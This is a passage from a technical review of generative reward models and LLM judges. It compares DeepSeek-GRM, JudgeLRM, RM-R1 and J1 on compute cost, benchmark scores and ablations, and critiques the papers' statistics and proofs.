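Reinforcement learning requires extra computation once, during training, and leaves the finished judge no slower than before. Voting over 32 samples means generating 32 times as much text for every item judged. Running the samples in parallel can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. If one judgment takes 500 tokens (word fragments), 32 take 16,000, while a scalar model reads each answer once and writes nothing.

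Filtering judgments is a better use of compute than sampling more of them. Eight filtered judgments score 72.0, a point more than 32 unfiltered ones, with roughly a quarter of the compute. Using only the judgment that the meta reward model rates highest out of 32 scores 71.5, which also beats counting all 32. Most of the gain over greedy decoding thus depends on the meta reward model, which is itself scalar, so the 72.8 is not clean evidence that generative judges beat scalar ones.

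DeepSeek's researchers also compare voting with using a bigger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge roughly match one judgment from a 671-billion-parameter model that went through only the first training stage. For judgments of similar length, the 32 votes need over 20 times as much computation, because the larger model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Voting does save memory and the expense of training a larger judge.

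### Which judges gain from repeated sampling

Voting over eight samples instead of one added 2.7 points for DeepSeek-GRM, but only 0.6 for the conventional judge and 0.3 for the hybrid. This may be because different samples of DeepSeek-GRM start from different principles and so examine the answers from different angles, but the ablation gives little support for this explanation. Without principles, voting over eight samples scores 68.0, which is 0.5 points above greedy decoding, and with principles the gain is 0.7 points.

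*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) makes a related argument, that a judge which outputs only a verdict can't benefit much from voting because it has no reasoning to vary. Its evidence comes from judges based on Qwen3-8B. On RewardBench's 456-item Chat Hard section, going from one vote to five raises the verdict-only judge from 67.21 to 67.43 (about one item) and a judge that writes out its evaluation from 69.8 to 70.5 (about three items). On RewardBench 2's section on precise instruction following, which has only 160 prompts, five votes raise the verdict-only judge from 35.94 to 41.56, a much larger gain. These results don't settle whether written reasoning makes voting work.

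An ordinary scalar model gains nothing from scoring the same response repeatedly, but a modified one can. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the single output with a component that samples rewards from a learned distribution, then averages several samples to get the final score without generating any text.

### Where the judge still loses

DeepSeek-GRM does worst against the scalar model on PPE Correctness, a benchmark whose answers can be checked. It scores 59.8 to the scalar model's 66.7, a gap far too large to be noise. Filtered voting over 32 samples raises its score to 63.2, still behind both the scalar and the pairwise model. Even with this voting, it also trails the scalar model on PPE Preference, 67.2 to 68.3.

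The DeepSeek researchers acknowledge that their judge trails scalar models on such verifiable tasks. They suggest that a scalar model may pick up hidden features of a correct solution, while a generative judge needs strong reasoning skills to work through it. That seems plausible, and it implies that a judge built on a stronger reasoning model should close the gap. Chen and colleagues, who later ranked DeepSeek-GRM below RM-R1, started from stronger reasoning models, and later experiments compare generative judges and scalar models on a shared base. The DeepSeek researchers propose longer reasoning or giving the judge a reference answer as remedies, though a reference answer is only available when someone already knows the solution.

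The DeepSeek-GRM paper also acknowledges that generative judges are much slower than scalar models of the same size, which limits their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. A policy in training produces a constant stream of answers that need scores, so the 32-vote system that gave the best results is also the hardest to run at that scale.

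## JudgeLRM and reinforcement learning against supervised training on the same judging data

The DeepSeek researchers didn't test whether extra supervised training would have helped their judge as much as reinforcement learning did. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to that comparison in *JudgeLRM*. (Nuo Chen led this work, while Xiusi Chen led RM-R1.) *JudgeLRM* trained two copies each of the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the same 100,000 examples. One copy had supervised fine-tuning, and the other had reinforcement learning only, with no distillation beforehand.

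The examples come from *JudgeLM*, an earlier project that collected open-ended questions, answers from language models, and GPT-4's judgments of those answers. Training therefore treats GPT-4's scores as correct for both copies.

### A reward for matching the scores

JudgeLRM reads a question with two answers, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The reward has four parts:

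- **Format:** +1 for a correct layout, −0.5 for scores outside the range, and −1 for severe errors.
- **Order:** +2 if the scores agree with GPT-4's on which answer wins or whether they tie, and −1.5 otherwise.
- **Closeness:** +1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or +0.6 if the order is right and the two scores are off by at most 2 in total.
- **Confidence:** +0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

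Suppose GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 4:

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

JudgeLRM uses GRPO, as RM-R1 does. But JudgeLRM can still learn from a pair when every sampled verdict is correct, because some verdicts come with better scores than others.

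### The gain over the supervised versions

The researchers used two test sets. JudgeLM's has 5,000 items with GPT-4's labels, and PandaLM's has about 1,000 items that people labelled as a win, a tie or a loss. Agreement is the share of items on which the judge matches the label. The paper's headline measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ (how many of the judge's verdicts of one kind are right) with recall $R$ (how many of the true cases of that kind it finds):

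$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Model | JudgeLM agreement | JudgeLM F1 | PandaLM agreement | PandaLM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no judge training | 72.29 | 71.23 | 68.50 | 51.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised | 83.58 | 75.05 | 70.57 | 66.10 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 83.72 | 84.61 | 77.68 | 72.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 76.85 | 78.28 | 63.96 | 59.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 82.00 | 83.06 | 73.57 | 67.98 |
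| JudgeLRM-7B | 83.74 | 84.73 | 78.28 | 75.05 |

JudgeLRM reports an average F1 gain of 8.14% over supervised training. This is probably a relative gain, because the four gaps in the table average 6.1 points, or 8.6% of the supervised scores.

The largest of the four gaps, 9.56 points for the 3B model on JudgeLM, looks like an error. The two 3B judges' rates of agreement with GPT-4 are within 0.14 points of each other. The supervised 3B model's F1 score doesn't match the one calculated from its listed precision and recall, although the other Qwen-based models' scores on this test set do. Its figures look like averages that give ties, which are rare, the same weight as wins and losses. If so, the 9.56-point gap compares two different measures. The other three gaps average 4.9 points.

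Agreement is easier to interpret. On JudgeLM, reinforcement learning raises agreement over supervised training by 0.14 points for the 3B model and 1.74 for the 7B model. The 7B gain is about the smallest difference between two training methods that would be detectable if runs vary by 0.5 points. On PandaLM, the gains are 7.11 points for the 3B model and 4.71 for the 7B model. Both are probably real, since the smallest detectable difference there is about 3 points.

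The gains are much larger on the human labels, even though both copies learned from GPT-4's. The supervised copies may have picked up more of GPT-4's tendencies as a judge, which help on GPT-4's labels but not on people's. The original JudgeLM-33B, a much larger supervised judge built on an older model, fits this pattern. It agrees with GPT-4 much more often than JudgeLRM-7B does (89.03% of items), but agrees with people less often (75.18%).

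### What else differs between the two copies

The supervised 7B model doesn't reason before it judges. In one PandaLM item, the task is to write study notes on the history of the USA. The first answer is vague and repetitive, while the second lists 14 dated events. The supervised model first scores both answers 5, then explains that the response was repetitive. Because a language model generates text in order, this explanation can't affect the scores before it. JudgeLRM-7B compares the answers first and then scores them 2 and 9. All three human annotators preferred the second answer.

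The experiment adds both reasoning before the verdict and reinforcement learning, so either could explain the gain. A third copy of the model, trained by supervision on judgments that put the explanation before the scores, would have separated their effects. RM-R1's ablation includes such a judge.

Removing the closeness and confidence parts of the reward lowered JudgeLRM-7B's agreement on PandaLM from 78.28 to 75.78 and its F1 from 75.05 to 70.36. Without them, it beat the supervised copy by 2.2 points in agreement, which is within the noise on 1,000 items, and by 2.4 points in F1. This version is the most relevant to RM-R1 and J1, whose rewards depend mainly on the verdict. About half of JudgeLRM's advantage in agreement, and two-thirds of its advantage in F1, came from rewarding the scores as well as the verdict.

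F1 can also fall when a judge is right just as often. In another experiment, the researchers added a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. Agreement stayed at 78.28, but F1 dropped from 75.05 to 71.34. Ties make up about 10% of PandaLM, so if the three outcomes have equal weight, roughly 100 items determine a third of the score. A judge can therefore lose several points by handling ties differently.

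The claim that JudgeLRM-7B beats DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, also depends on ties. JudgeLRM has the higher F1 score (75.05 against 72.48), but DeepSeek-R1 agrees with people slightly more often (78.67 against 78.28). Without the tied items, their F1 scores are nearly equal, at 83.47 and 83.38. Tie-free results for the supervised copies would be useful because most reward-model benchmarks have no ties, but the paper doesn't give them.

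### The analysis by domain

JudgeLRM argues that supervised training handles judging badly because judging is a reasoning task. It tests this by sorting PandaLM items into five domains, according to the app that inspired each question, and estimating the share of items in each domain that need reasoning to judge. All scores below are F1 for the 7B models.

| Domain | Items | Need reasoning | No judge training | Supervised | JudgeLRM | Gain over supervised |
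|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and productivity | 105 | 6.67% | 59.71 | 74.88 | 74.86 | −0.02 |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.54% | 50.08 | 58.43 | 60.15 | 1.72 |
| Search and information | 108 | 18.52% | 44.06 | 58.11 | 60.41 | 2.30 |
| Everyday life | 190 | 24.21% | 57.15 | 60.75 | 65.01 | 4.26 |
| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.72% | 56.95 | 62.52 | 67.01 | 4.49 |

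The gain rises with the share of items that need reasoning. The fitted line is

$$y = 0.2x - 1.05, \qquad R^2 = 0.95,$$

where $x$ is that share in percent and $y$ is the gain in points. The line reaches zero at $x = 1.05/0.2 = 5.25\%$, just below the lowest domain in the data. Above that, each extra 10 percentage points of reasoning items goes with about 2 more points of gain.

The paper's figure caption calls this line a "negative linear trend", although the slope is positive and the same sentence mentions greater gains. The main text calls 0.20 a correlation coefficient, but it is the slope, and the correlation is about 0.98. The text also gives the untrained model as the baseline, but the domain scores reproduce the line only if the baseline is the supervised model.

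A more serious problem is that the line is fitted to only five noisy data points. With 104 to 195 items per domain, a gap between two judges has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points under Wang's rule, yet all five data points lie within half a point of the line. Either the two judges make nearly the same errors, far more than most pairs of models do, or the fit is partly luck. With noise of the usual size, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the slope itself.

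The labels for "needs reasoning" are also doubtful. They come from a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 10 of how much reasoning a judgment requires, with 5 or more counting as "needs reasoning". One item asks for the solution of $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, and the two answers are $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. It got a 3, so it was labeled as not needing reasoning, while the history notes got a 7. The explanation for the 3 was that checking the answers is simple and that $x = 2$ is correct. But substituting 2 gives −20, and the only real solution is 4. The human annotators recorded a tie, since both answers are wrong.

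JudgeLRM's gain over the model with no judge training tends to shrink as the reasoning share rises, by about 0.2 points for each percentage point. The supervised copy's gain shrinks twice as fast, by 0.41 points, and the difference between these two slopes is the slope of the line in the paper. The line therefore shows that reinforcement learning loses less of its benefit than supervised training does as the reasoning share rises, not that it helps most where reasoning matters most.

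The five domains contain 702 items, and their listed apps don't include Wolfram Alpha, a tool for maths and science questions. The paper reports the 35 Wolfram Alpha items separately. JudgeLRM-7B gets 21 of them right and the supervised copy gets 17, a difference in the same direction but of only four items.

### How JudgeLRM does on other benchmarks

*J4R (2025)*, which also trains judges by reinforcement learning, objects that JudgeLRM was evaluated on only two benchmarks, neither of which tests reasoning. *RM-R1* later tested JudgeLRM on three of the benchmarks that most reward-model papers use. The table shows its scores beside those of models of similar size.

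| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | reasoning judge | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 |
| RM-R1, 7B from Qwen2.5 chat model | reasoning judge | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | scalar | 82.8 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | scalar | 90.4 | 67.7 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |

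JudgeLRM is last on all three. It does better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which expose style bias. Only two of the 15 scalar models in RM-R1's full table beat its score of 54.8 there. JudgeLRM seems less easily swayed by formatting than most scalar models, but its deficit on the easier comparisons outweighs that advantage.

*RM-R1* promotes a rival to JudgeLRM, so an independent check of its JudgeLRM scores is useful. *OpenRubrics* (2025), which promotes a different judge, gives JudgeLRM-7B 92.1 on RewardBench's Chat section and 56.1 on Chat Hard, both within a point of the 92.9 and 56.4 that *RM-R1* reports for it. The low Chat Hard score is therefore unlikely to come from a mistake in one group's set-up. *OpenRubrics* also reports that JudgeLRM scored well above the 7B RM-R1 model on pairs made from FollowBench, an instruction-following test (79.8 against 56.3), but below it on average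 over ten tests (53.8 against 61.7).

Model size doesn't explain the weak results. The 7B RM-R1, which started from a chat model of the same family and size, scores 10 points higher on RewardBench. *CompassJudger-2 (2025)* lists two other 7B judges, trained with other methods, at 88.2 and 91.0.

The training data is a better explanation. JudgeLRM almost matches the 7B RM-R1 on Chat, 92.9 to 94.1, but trails by 18 points on Chat Hard, 13 on the reasoning section (maths and code), and 7 on safety. RM-R1's training data covers these areas: about two-thirds of its 72,000 pairs are on reasoning tasks, 6,700 are on safety, and 8,500 target the bias towards longer answers. JudgeLRM was trained only on GPT-4's scores on open-ended questions. The problem is probably the choice of questions more than the use of GPT-4 as labeller, because JudgeLRM agrees well with people on PandaLM. But RM-R1 was also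 distilled from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Prompt format may contribute, but the evidence is thin, consisting of one example and two benchmark results. JudgeLRM's prompt lists "level of detail" among its criteria, which could favour long answers even though the prompt also warns against length bias. In one *OpenRubrics* example, the user asks for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs, and JudgeLRM prefers the longer answer that breaks this rule because it is more vivid. JudgeLRM's whole-number scores can also tie on benchmarks that allow no ties. *OpenRubrics* reports 46.0 and 47.5 for JudgeLRM on two pairwise instruction-following tests, slightly below chance. Counting ties as errors could produce such results, but the paper doesn't explain how it handled ties.

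JudgeLRM also reasons much less than RM-R1. In the *OpenRubrics* timing test, it takes 26 seconds for 100 items, against 260 for the 7B RM-R1. Its training capped judgments at 2,048 tokens and prompts at 1,024, each a quarter of RM-R1's limit. Short reasoning would hurt most on maths and code, where JudgeLRM is weak, but nobody has retrained it with higher limits to test whether brief reasoning is the cause.

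Papers such as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* still use JudgeLRM as a baseline. Beating it on these benchmarks is not a demanding test, since 8-billion-parameter scalar models from 2024 already do. Its weak scores there don't refute its gain over supervised training, because neither evaluation includes the supervised Qwen copies, which might well have done worse.

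## RM-R1 and what its ablations attribute to reinforcement learning

RM-R1 (Chen et al.) includes a supervised judge that reasons before giving its verdict, which the JudgeLRM experiment lacked. Comparing that judge with the finished RM-R1 model gives a better estimate of what reinforcement learning adds.

### Distilled judgments, then reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues started with about 72,000 preference pairs. Three-quarters came from a public Skywork dataset, from which they had first removed a subset where a formatting marker gave away the rejected answer. The rest were 8,000 pairs of code and 10,000 pairs of maths solutions.

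RM-R1 used about 12% of the pairs, or 8,700, for distillation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged each pair, and about a quarter of its judgments were wrong, mostly on harder chat questions. For each wrong judgment, OpenAI's o3 received the faulty text and the correct verdict, and wrote a new judgment to match. Claude went first because it was more careful about safety, while o3 was better at hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. A Qwen2.5 chat model then learned to reproduce the finished judgments. o3 wrote about a quarter of these already knowing the verdict, the same set-up that sometimes led DeepSeek's model to skip the reasoning.

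The second stage is GRPO on the other 64,000 pairs, with a reward that depends only on the verdict. Each training step uses 1,024 pairs, so a single pass takes about 63 steps. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding correct formatting and found no significant difference.

The judge's prompt has it sort each question into one of two types. For chat questions, which include safety questions, the judge writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), justifies it, and compares the answers against it. For questions that involve maths, code or multi-step reasoning, the judge first solves the problem, then checks both answers against its solution.

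In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone weights relevance most heavily and prefers a bare list of 11 symptoms. The judge also trained by distillation weights accuracy most heavily and prefers an answer that explains seven symptoms, partly because the longer list includes "vision loss", which it calls untypical. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation teaches better criteria. The criteria are better, but the judge applies them poorly. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, and the preferred answer omits jaundice and swollen hands and feet, which are common symptoms. The judgment would still earn the full reward in training because its verdict matches the label.

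A second family of RM-R1 models starts from Qwen models that had already been fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. These models skip the distillation stage and use all 72,000 pairs for reinforcement learning. They are prompted to give a verdict, with no mention of rubrics or question types.

### Where the lead over scalar models comes from

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
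|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1 32B, from chat model | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 32B, from reasoning model | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim a lead of "up to 4.9%" over much larger models. This matches the relative gain over GPT-4o, which averages 77.7. The lead over the best scalar model is 2.7 points, or 3.4%.

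All of that lead comes from RM-Bench, which adds 4.3 points to the difference in averages, while the other two benchmarks subtract 1.6. The next table breaks RM-Bench down by subject and difficulty. The right answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons and the less elaborate style in "hard" ones. The second row gives the best score in each column among the 15 scalar models.

| Model | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
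|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 65.6 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 |
| Best scalar score | 71.4 | 59.4 | 71.3 | 95.7 | 91.8 | 76.1 | 56.1 |
| RM-R1 32B, from chat model | 80.2 | 66.8 | 75.3 | 93.9 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| RM-R1 32B, from reasoning model | 91.8 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 95.4 | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 |

The reasoning-based version leads INF-ORM by 26.2 points in maths and 17.3 in code, which together make up 84% of its RM-Bench lead. It is level with INF-ORM in safety and 7.9 points ahead in chat. Its chat lead over the best scalar model in that category is only 2.9 points, which could easily be chance with 129 prompts.

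This pattern makes sense if the advantage comes from solving the problem before judging the answers. A judge that has solved an equation can compare its result with each answer, whatever the formatting. A scalar model has to detect the mistake in one pass, and elaborate formatting seems to make that harder. INF-ORM, a scalar model, is 2.3 points ahead on easy comparisons and 31.9 behind on hard ones.

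But a lead in maths may come from the starting model rather than from reinforcement learning. The two 32B versions of RM-R1 went through similar reinforcement learning, yet the one that started from a reasoning model scores 11.6 points higher in maths and 7.3 higher in code. Even the 7B model from the reasoning family beats the 32B model from the chat family in maths, by 83.9 to 80.2. The tables don't include scores for the DeepSeek-distilled models prompted as judges before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the best average, 81.5, was due to the training.

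At small sizes, RM-R1 scores lower when it starts from a reasoning model than when it starts from a chat model. The 7B reasoning-based version averages 69.2, compared with 73.9 for the chat-based version, and trails it by 11.3 points on RMB.

On RewardBench, more than half of the chat-based version's deficit against INF-ORM comes from Chat Hard, where it scores 83.1 and INF-ORM scores 91.0. INF-ORM, a scalar model, also leads on the reasoning section, with 99.1 against 95.2 and 96.8 for the two versions of RM-R1. That section consists of maths and code, the subjects in which INF-ORM does badly on RM-Bench. How good a scalar model looks at judging maths therefore depends heavily on how the benchmark's designers produced the wrong answers.

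The chat-based version's 2.5-point lead over INF-ORM on RMB comes from harmlessness, where it scores 80.9 to INF-ORM's 76.7 on pairs and 68.2 to 60.7 on best-of-N lists. INF-ORM is slightly ahead on helpfulness.

### The 32B ablations

For the ablations, Chen and colleagues trained several judges from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, some of them on bare verdicts without reasoning.

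| Training | Pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdicts | 9,000 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.8 |
| Distillation | 9,000 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.1 |
| Bare verdicts | 72,000 | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then bare verdicts | 72,000 | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 72,000 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

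The paper lists averages of 76.6 and 79.2 for the first two rows, but averaging the scores gives 76.8 and 79.1. Distillation therefore adds 2.3 points on the same pairs, not the 2.6 implied by the listed averages. Another version of the paper by Chen and colleagues gives RM-R1 92.9 on RewardBench instead of 91.4, which probably explains the 92.9 in the Skywork-Reward-V2 table. That score would raise RM-R1's RewardBench gain over bare verdicts from 0.5 points to 2.0.

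With all 72,000 pairs, RM-R1 beats the bare-verdict judge by 3.8 points on average. The gain is 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 0.5 on RewardBench, which is within the noise. These results support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning training beats supervised fine-tuning on answers alone. They don't show that reinforcement learning is the reason, because RM-R1 differs from the bare-verdict judge in both its reasoning and its training method.

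RMB accounts for almost two-thirds of the gain, and most of the improvement on RMB comes from distillation, which raises the score from 66.9 to 72.0 on the same 9,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs adds only one more point.

Training on verdicts alone, by contrast, seems to hurt on RMB. Using eight times as many pairs lowers the score from 66.9 to 65.9. When Chen and colleagues trained the distilled judge to answer immediately, its RMB score fell from 72.0 to 65.4, and its overall average also fell, despite the extra data. They describe this judge as the direct comparison for RM-R1, since both start from distillation. But it no longer reasons when tested, so it is a poor stand-in for a supervised judge that does.

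Comparing distillation alone with the full recipe gives the best estimate of what reinforcement learning adds. The full recipe scores 2.4 points higher on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB, or 2.1 on average. The average gain is probably real, since a difference of about 1.7 points would be enough to tell two methods apart if training runs vary by half a point.

However, the 64,000 extra pairs may account for part of the gain. Distillation on all 72,000 pairs would test this, but it would have required another 64,000 judgments from Claude and o3. Extra pairs raised the bare-verdict judge's score by only 0.6 points, but they might help a judge that learns from written reasoning more. Distillation on a small sample had already raised the score about as much as reinforcement learning and the extra pairs did together.

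### Model size and length of reasoning

The chat-based versions of RM-R1 average 73.9 at 7 billion parameters, 77.8 at 14 billion and 81.2 at 32 billion. Chen and colleagues plot each model's relative improvement over its untrained base, find that larger models gain more, and extend a straight line to 3 and 72 billion parameters. They write that this strongly supports a scaling law. The trend may well continue, but a line through three points is weak evidence for a law, especially when each point comes from a single training run.

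RM-R1 also trained 14-billion-parameter judges with limits on judgment length, from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and found that accuracy rose with the limit. Each limit applied during both training and testing, so the result could mean that longer reasoning helps a trained judge, helps a judge learn, or both.

Longer judgments also take more time and computation when the judge supplies rewards for training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy could generate its next batch of answers while the judge scores the current one. If the two jobs take about the same time, judging adds little delay. This overlap doesn't reduce the computation, though, and the judge needs its own hardware.

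### Reinforcement learning without distillation

In another ablation, RM-R1 builds up the recipe in steps and tests each step on RewardBench. The "plain prompt" tells the judge to compare the answers before giving its verdict, without using rubrics or question types.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
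| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and question types | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With distillation as well (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it provides 3.7 of the 5.6 points that the full recipe gains over the untrained model. The bare-verdict judge, which uses a much simpler method, scores 90.9. Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt scores 1.4 points lower, and adding rubrics and question types only brings it level. The 1.4-point gap suggests that the bare-verdict judge is better than the plain-prompt model on RewardBench, but it is not enough to suggest that the simpler method would win again in new training runs.

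In Chen and colleagues' table, distillation raises Chat by 3.0 points but lowers Reasoning by 1.1, although they write that it improves performance "across all axes". Most of distillation's benefit on RewardBench is therefore in ordinary chat, where reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse than before any training.

This ablation covers only RewardBench, where even the finished RM-R1 barely beats models that output only a verdict. RM-R1's advantage is on RM-Bench and RMB, but the versions without distillation have no scores on either, so it is unclear how well reinforcement learning alone would generalise to them.

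Training without distillation was also less stable. In a 14-billion-parameter run, judgments grew steadily longer, and the reward dropped sharply near the end. A run that began with distillation improved smoothly. If the 32B judges trained without distillation suffered a similar drop, their final scores would understate what the method can do with an earlier checkpoint. The two reward curves use different scales because the run without distillation earned an extra point for correct formatting. A reward of 1.7 in that run and 0.4 in the other both mean 70% of verdicts were right, assuming perfect formatting.

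### The missing scalar model

None of the tables includes a Bradley-Terry model trained from Qwen2.5 on the same 72,000 pairs. The bare-verdict judge is the nearest substitute, but it reads both answers together and outputs a letter, so we can't infer from its results what a scalar model would have scored.

Skywork's developers trained Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the scalar models compared with RM-R1, on the dataset that supplied three-quarters of RM-R1's training pairs. The Skywork model averages 77.3 over the three benchmarks, about the same as the 32B judge that outputs only a verdict and 3.4 points more than the 7B RM-R1 built on a chat model.

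Most of the scalar model's lead over the 7B RM-R1 judge comes from RewardBench, where Chen and colleagues mark its score as possibly contaminated. On the other two benchmarks, the scalar model averages 69.7 and RM-R1 68.3, a gap that could be noise. The two models also have different bases, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, it provides no evidence that reasoning and reinforcement learning make better use of these preference pairs than scalar training does at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and RM-R1's advantage over scalar models may depend on a larger base model.

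*Think Twice* (2025), which presents another reasoning reward model, has the same gap. It took its baselines largely from the RM-R1 paper, and none of the scalar models among them starts from Qwen.

### The argument that reinforcement learning generalises better

In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues justify the second training stage by saying that distillation often overfits to patterns in its data and that "RL is known for better generalization". They try to prove a similar claim in an appendix to the paper.

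In the proof, a judge can use either of two features. The robust feature always gives the correct verdict. The trivial feature is a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer, that usually gives the correct verdict. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of supervised training examples on which the shortcut fails, and $\delta$ the share on which it fails in the reinforcement learning environment. Switching from the shortcut to the robust feature reduces the supervised loss by $\varepsilon$ and raises the expected reward by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, reinforcement learning pushes the judge away from the shortcut more strongly than supervised training does.

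To show that $\delta$ is larger, Chen and colleagues assume that the supervised data are the high-reward part of the environment, and that the shortcut fails more often in the low-reward part. If the high-reward part makes up a share $\alpha$ of the environment, and the shortcut fails on a share $p_L$ of the low-reward part, then

$$\delta = \alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)\,p_L, \qquad \delta - \varepsilon = (1-\alpha)(p_L - \varepsilon) > 0.$$

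Suppose 80% of the environment is high-reward, and the shortcut fails on 1% of that part and 20% of the rest. Then $\delta$ is 4.8%, and the incentive to drop the shortcut is almost five times as strong under reinforcement learning.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions don't fit RM-R1 very well. If the examples are preference pairs, there was no high-reward filter. Both training stages drew on the same collection of pairs, and when Claude judged a pair wrongly, Chen and colleagues had o3 correct the judgment rather than discarding the pair. The hard cases, where shortcuts are most likely to fail, therefore stayed in the distillation data. The bare-verdict judge trained on all 72,000 pairs, which makes $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ essentially equal. The theorem therefore predicts no advantage for reinforcement learning over that judge, but RM-R1 beats it by 3.8 points.

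Chen and colleagues add that a finite supervised dataset might contain none of the shortcut's failures. If the shortcut fails on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples, the probability that $N$ examples contain no failure is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For 8,700 examples to have an even chance of containing none, the shortcut would have to fail on fewer than one example in 12,000. Failures that rare would hardly explain differences of several points on a benchmark.

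The argument is more plausible if the examples are whole judgments. Distillation shows the judge only good reasoning from a stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning lets the judge make its own mistakes and penalises them. Chen and colleagues suggest this reading when they describe reinforcement learning as exploring low-reward regions. But their proof doesn't model exploration. It treats the environment as fixed and has the judge make a single choice for each input, so nothing the judge does changes what it encounters next.

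Reinforcement learning rewards RM-R1 for its judgments on training pairs, not on the benchmark. If a shortcut works on all of the training pairs, $\delta$ is zero and the judge earns no extra reward by dropping it. A result about training pairs therefore doesn't by itself imply better performance on unfamiliar ones.

Finally, both objectives in the proof have the same best solution, so the theorem describes the size of an incentive, not what training will find. GRPO can fail to learn from the cases that matter most here. When a shortcut leads the judge to the wrong verdict 95% of the time, all seven sampled judgments will be wrong in 70% of attempts, and the judge learns nothing from the pair in those attempts. Supervised training makes some of its largest corrections on such confident mistakes.

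## J1 and the comparison with judges trained offline

RM-R1's chat-based versions learned from stronger models' judgments before reinforcement learning began. J1, developed by Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta, skips that stage and applies GRPO directly to existing Llama and Qwen models. Four of its seven authors also worked on EvalPlanner, an earlier reasoning judge with the same 70-billion-parameter base and the same kind of training pairs. EvalPlanner learned offline, from judgments collected before each round of training, so comparing the two gives some idea of what online training adds.

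### Pairs with a known right verdict

Most chat prompts have no answer key, so Whitehouse and colleagues construct pairs of answers in which they already know which one is better. For maths, they pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For ordinary chat, a language model changes the user's question slightly and writes a good answer to the changed version. That answer is then used as the rejected answer to the original question.

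One original question describes a table, a bag and a box in a line and asks whether the arrangement is possible. The chosen answer, "impossible", is correct. The rejected answer, "possible", is correct only for a version of the question with the objects in different positions.

J1 and EvalPlanner each used about 22,000 synthetic pairs, less than a third of RM-R1's 72,000. EvalPlanner's pairs came from 17,588 chat prompts and 4,141 maths problems (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*).

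The chat pairs resemble part of RewardBench, whose Chat Hard section includes polished answers to a slightly different question. This resemblance may raise both judges' scores on that section. Saha and colleagues trained one version of EvalPlanner on 2,500 chat prompts and another on 2,500 maths problems. The chat version scored 82.9 on Chat Hard and the maths version scored 79.8, which is consistent with such an effect, although a gap of 3.1 points on 456 items could be noise.

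### What the consistency reward changes

The table shows how the consistency reward and training on both orders affect the 8-billion-parameter judge. "Average" is its mean accuracy over the two orders, and "both" is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders.

| Training | PPE Correctness, average | PPE Correctness, both | JudgeBench, average | JudgeBench, both |
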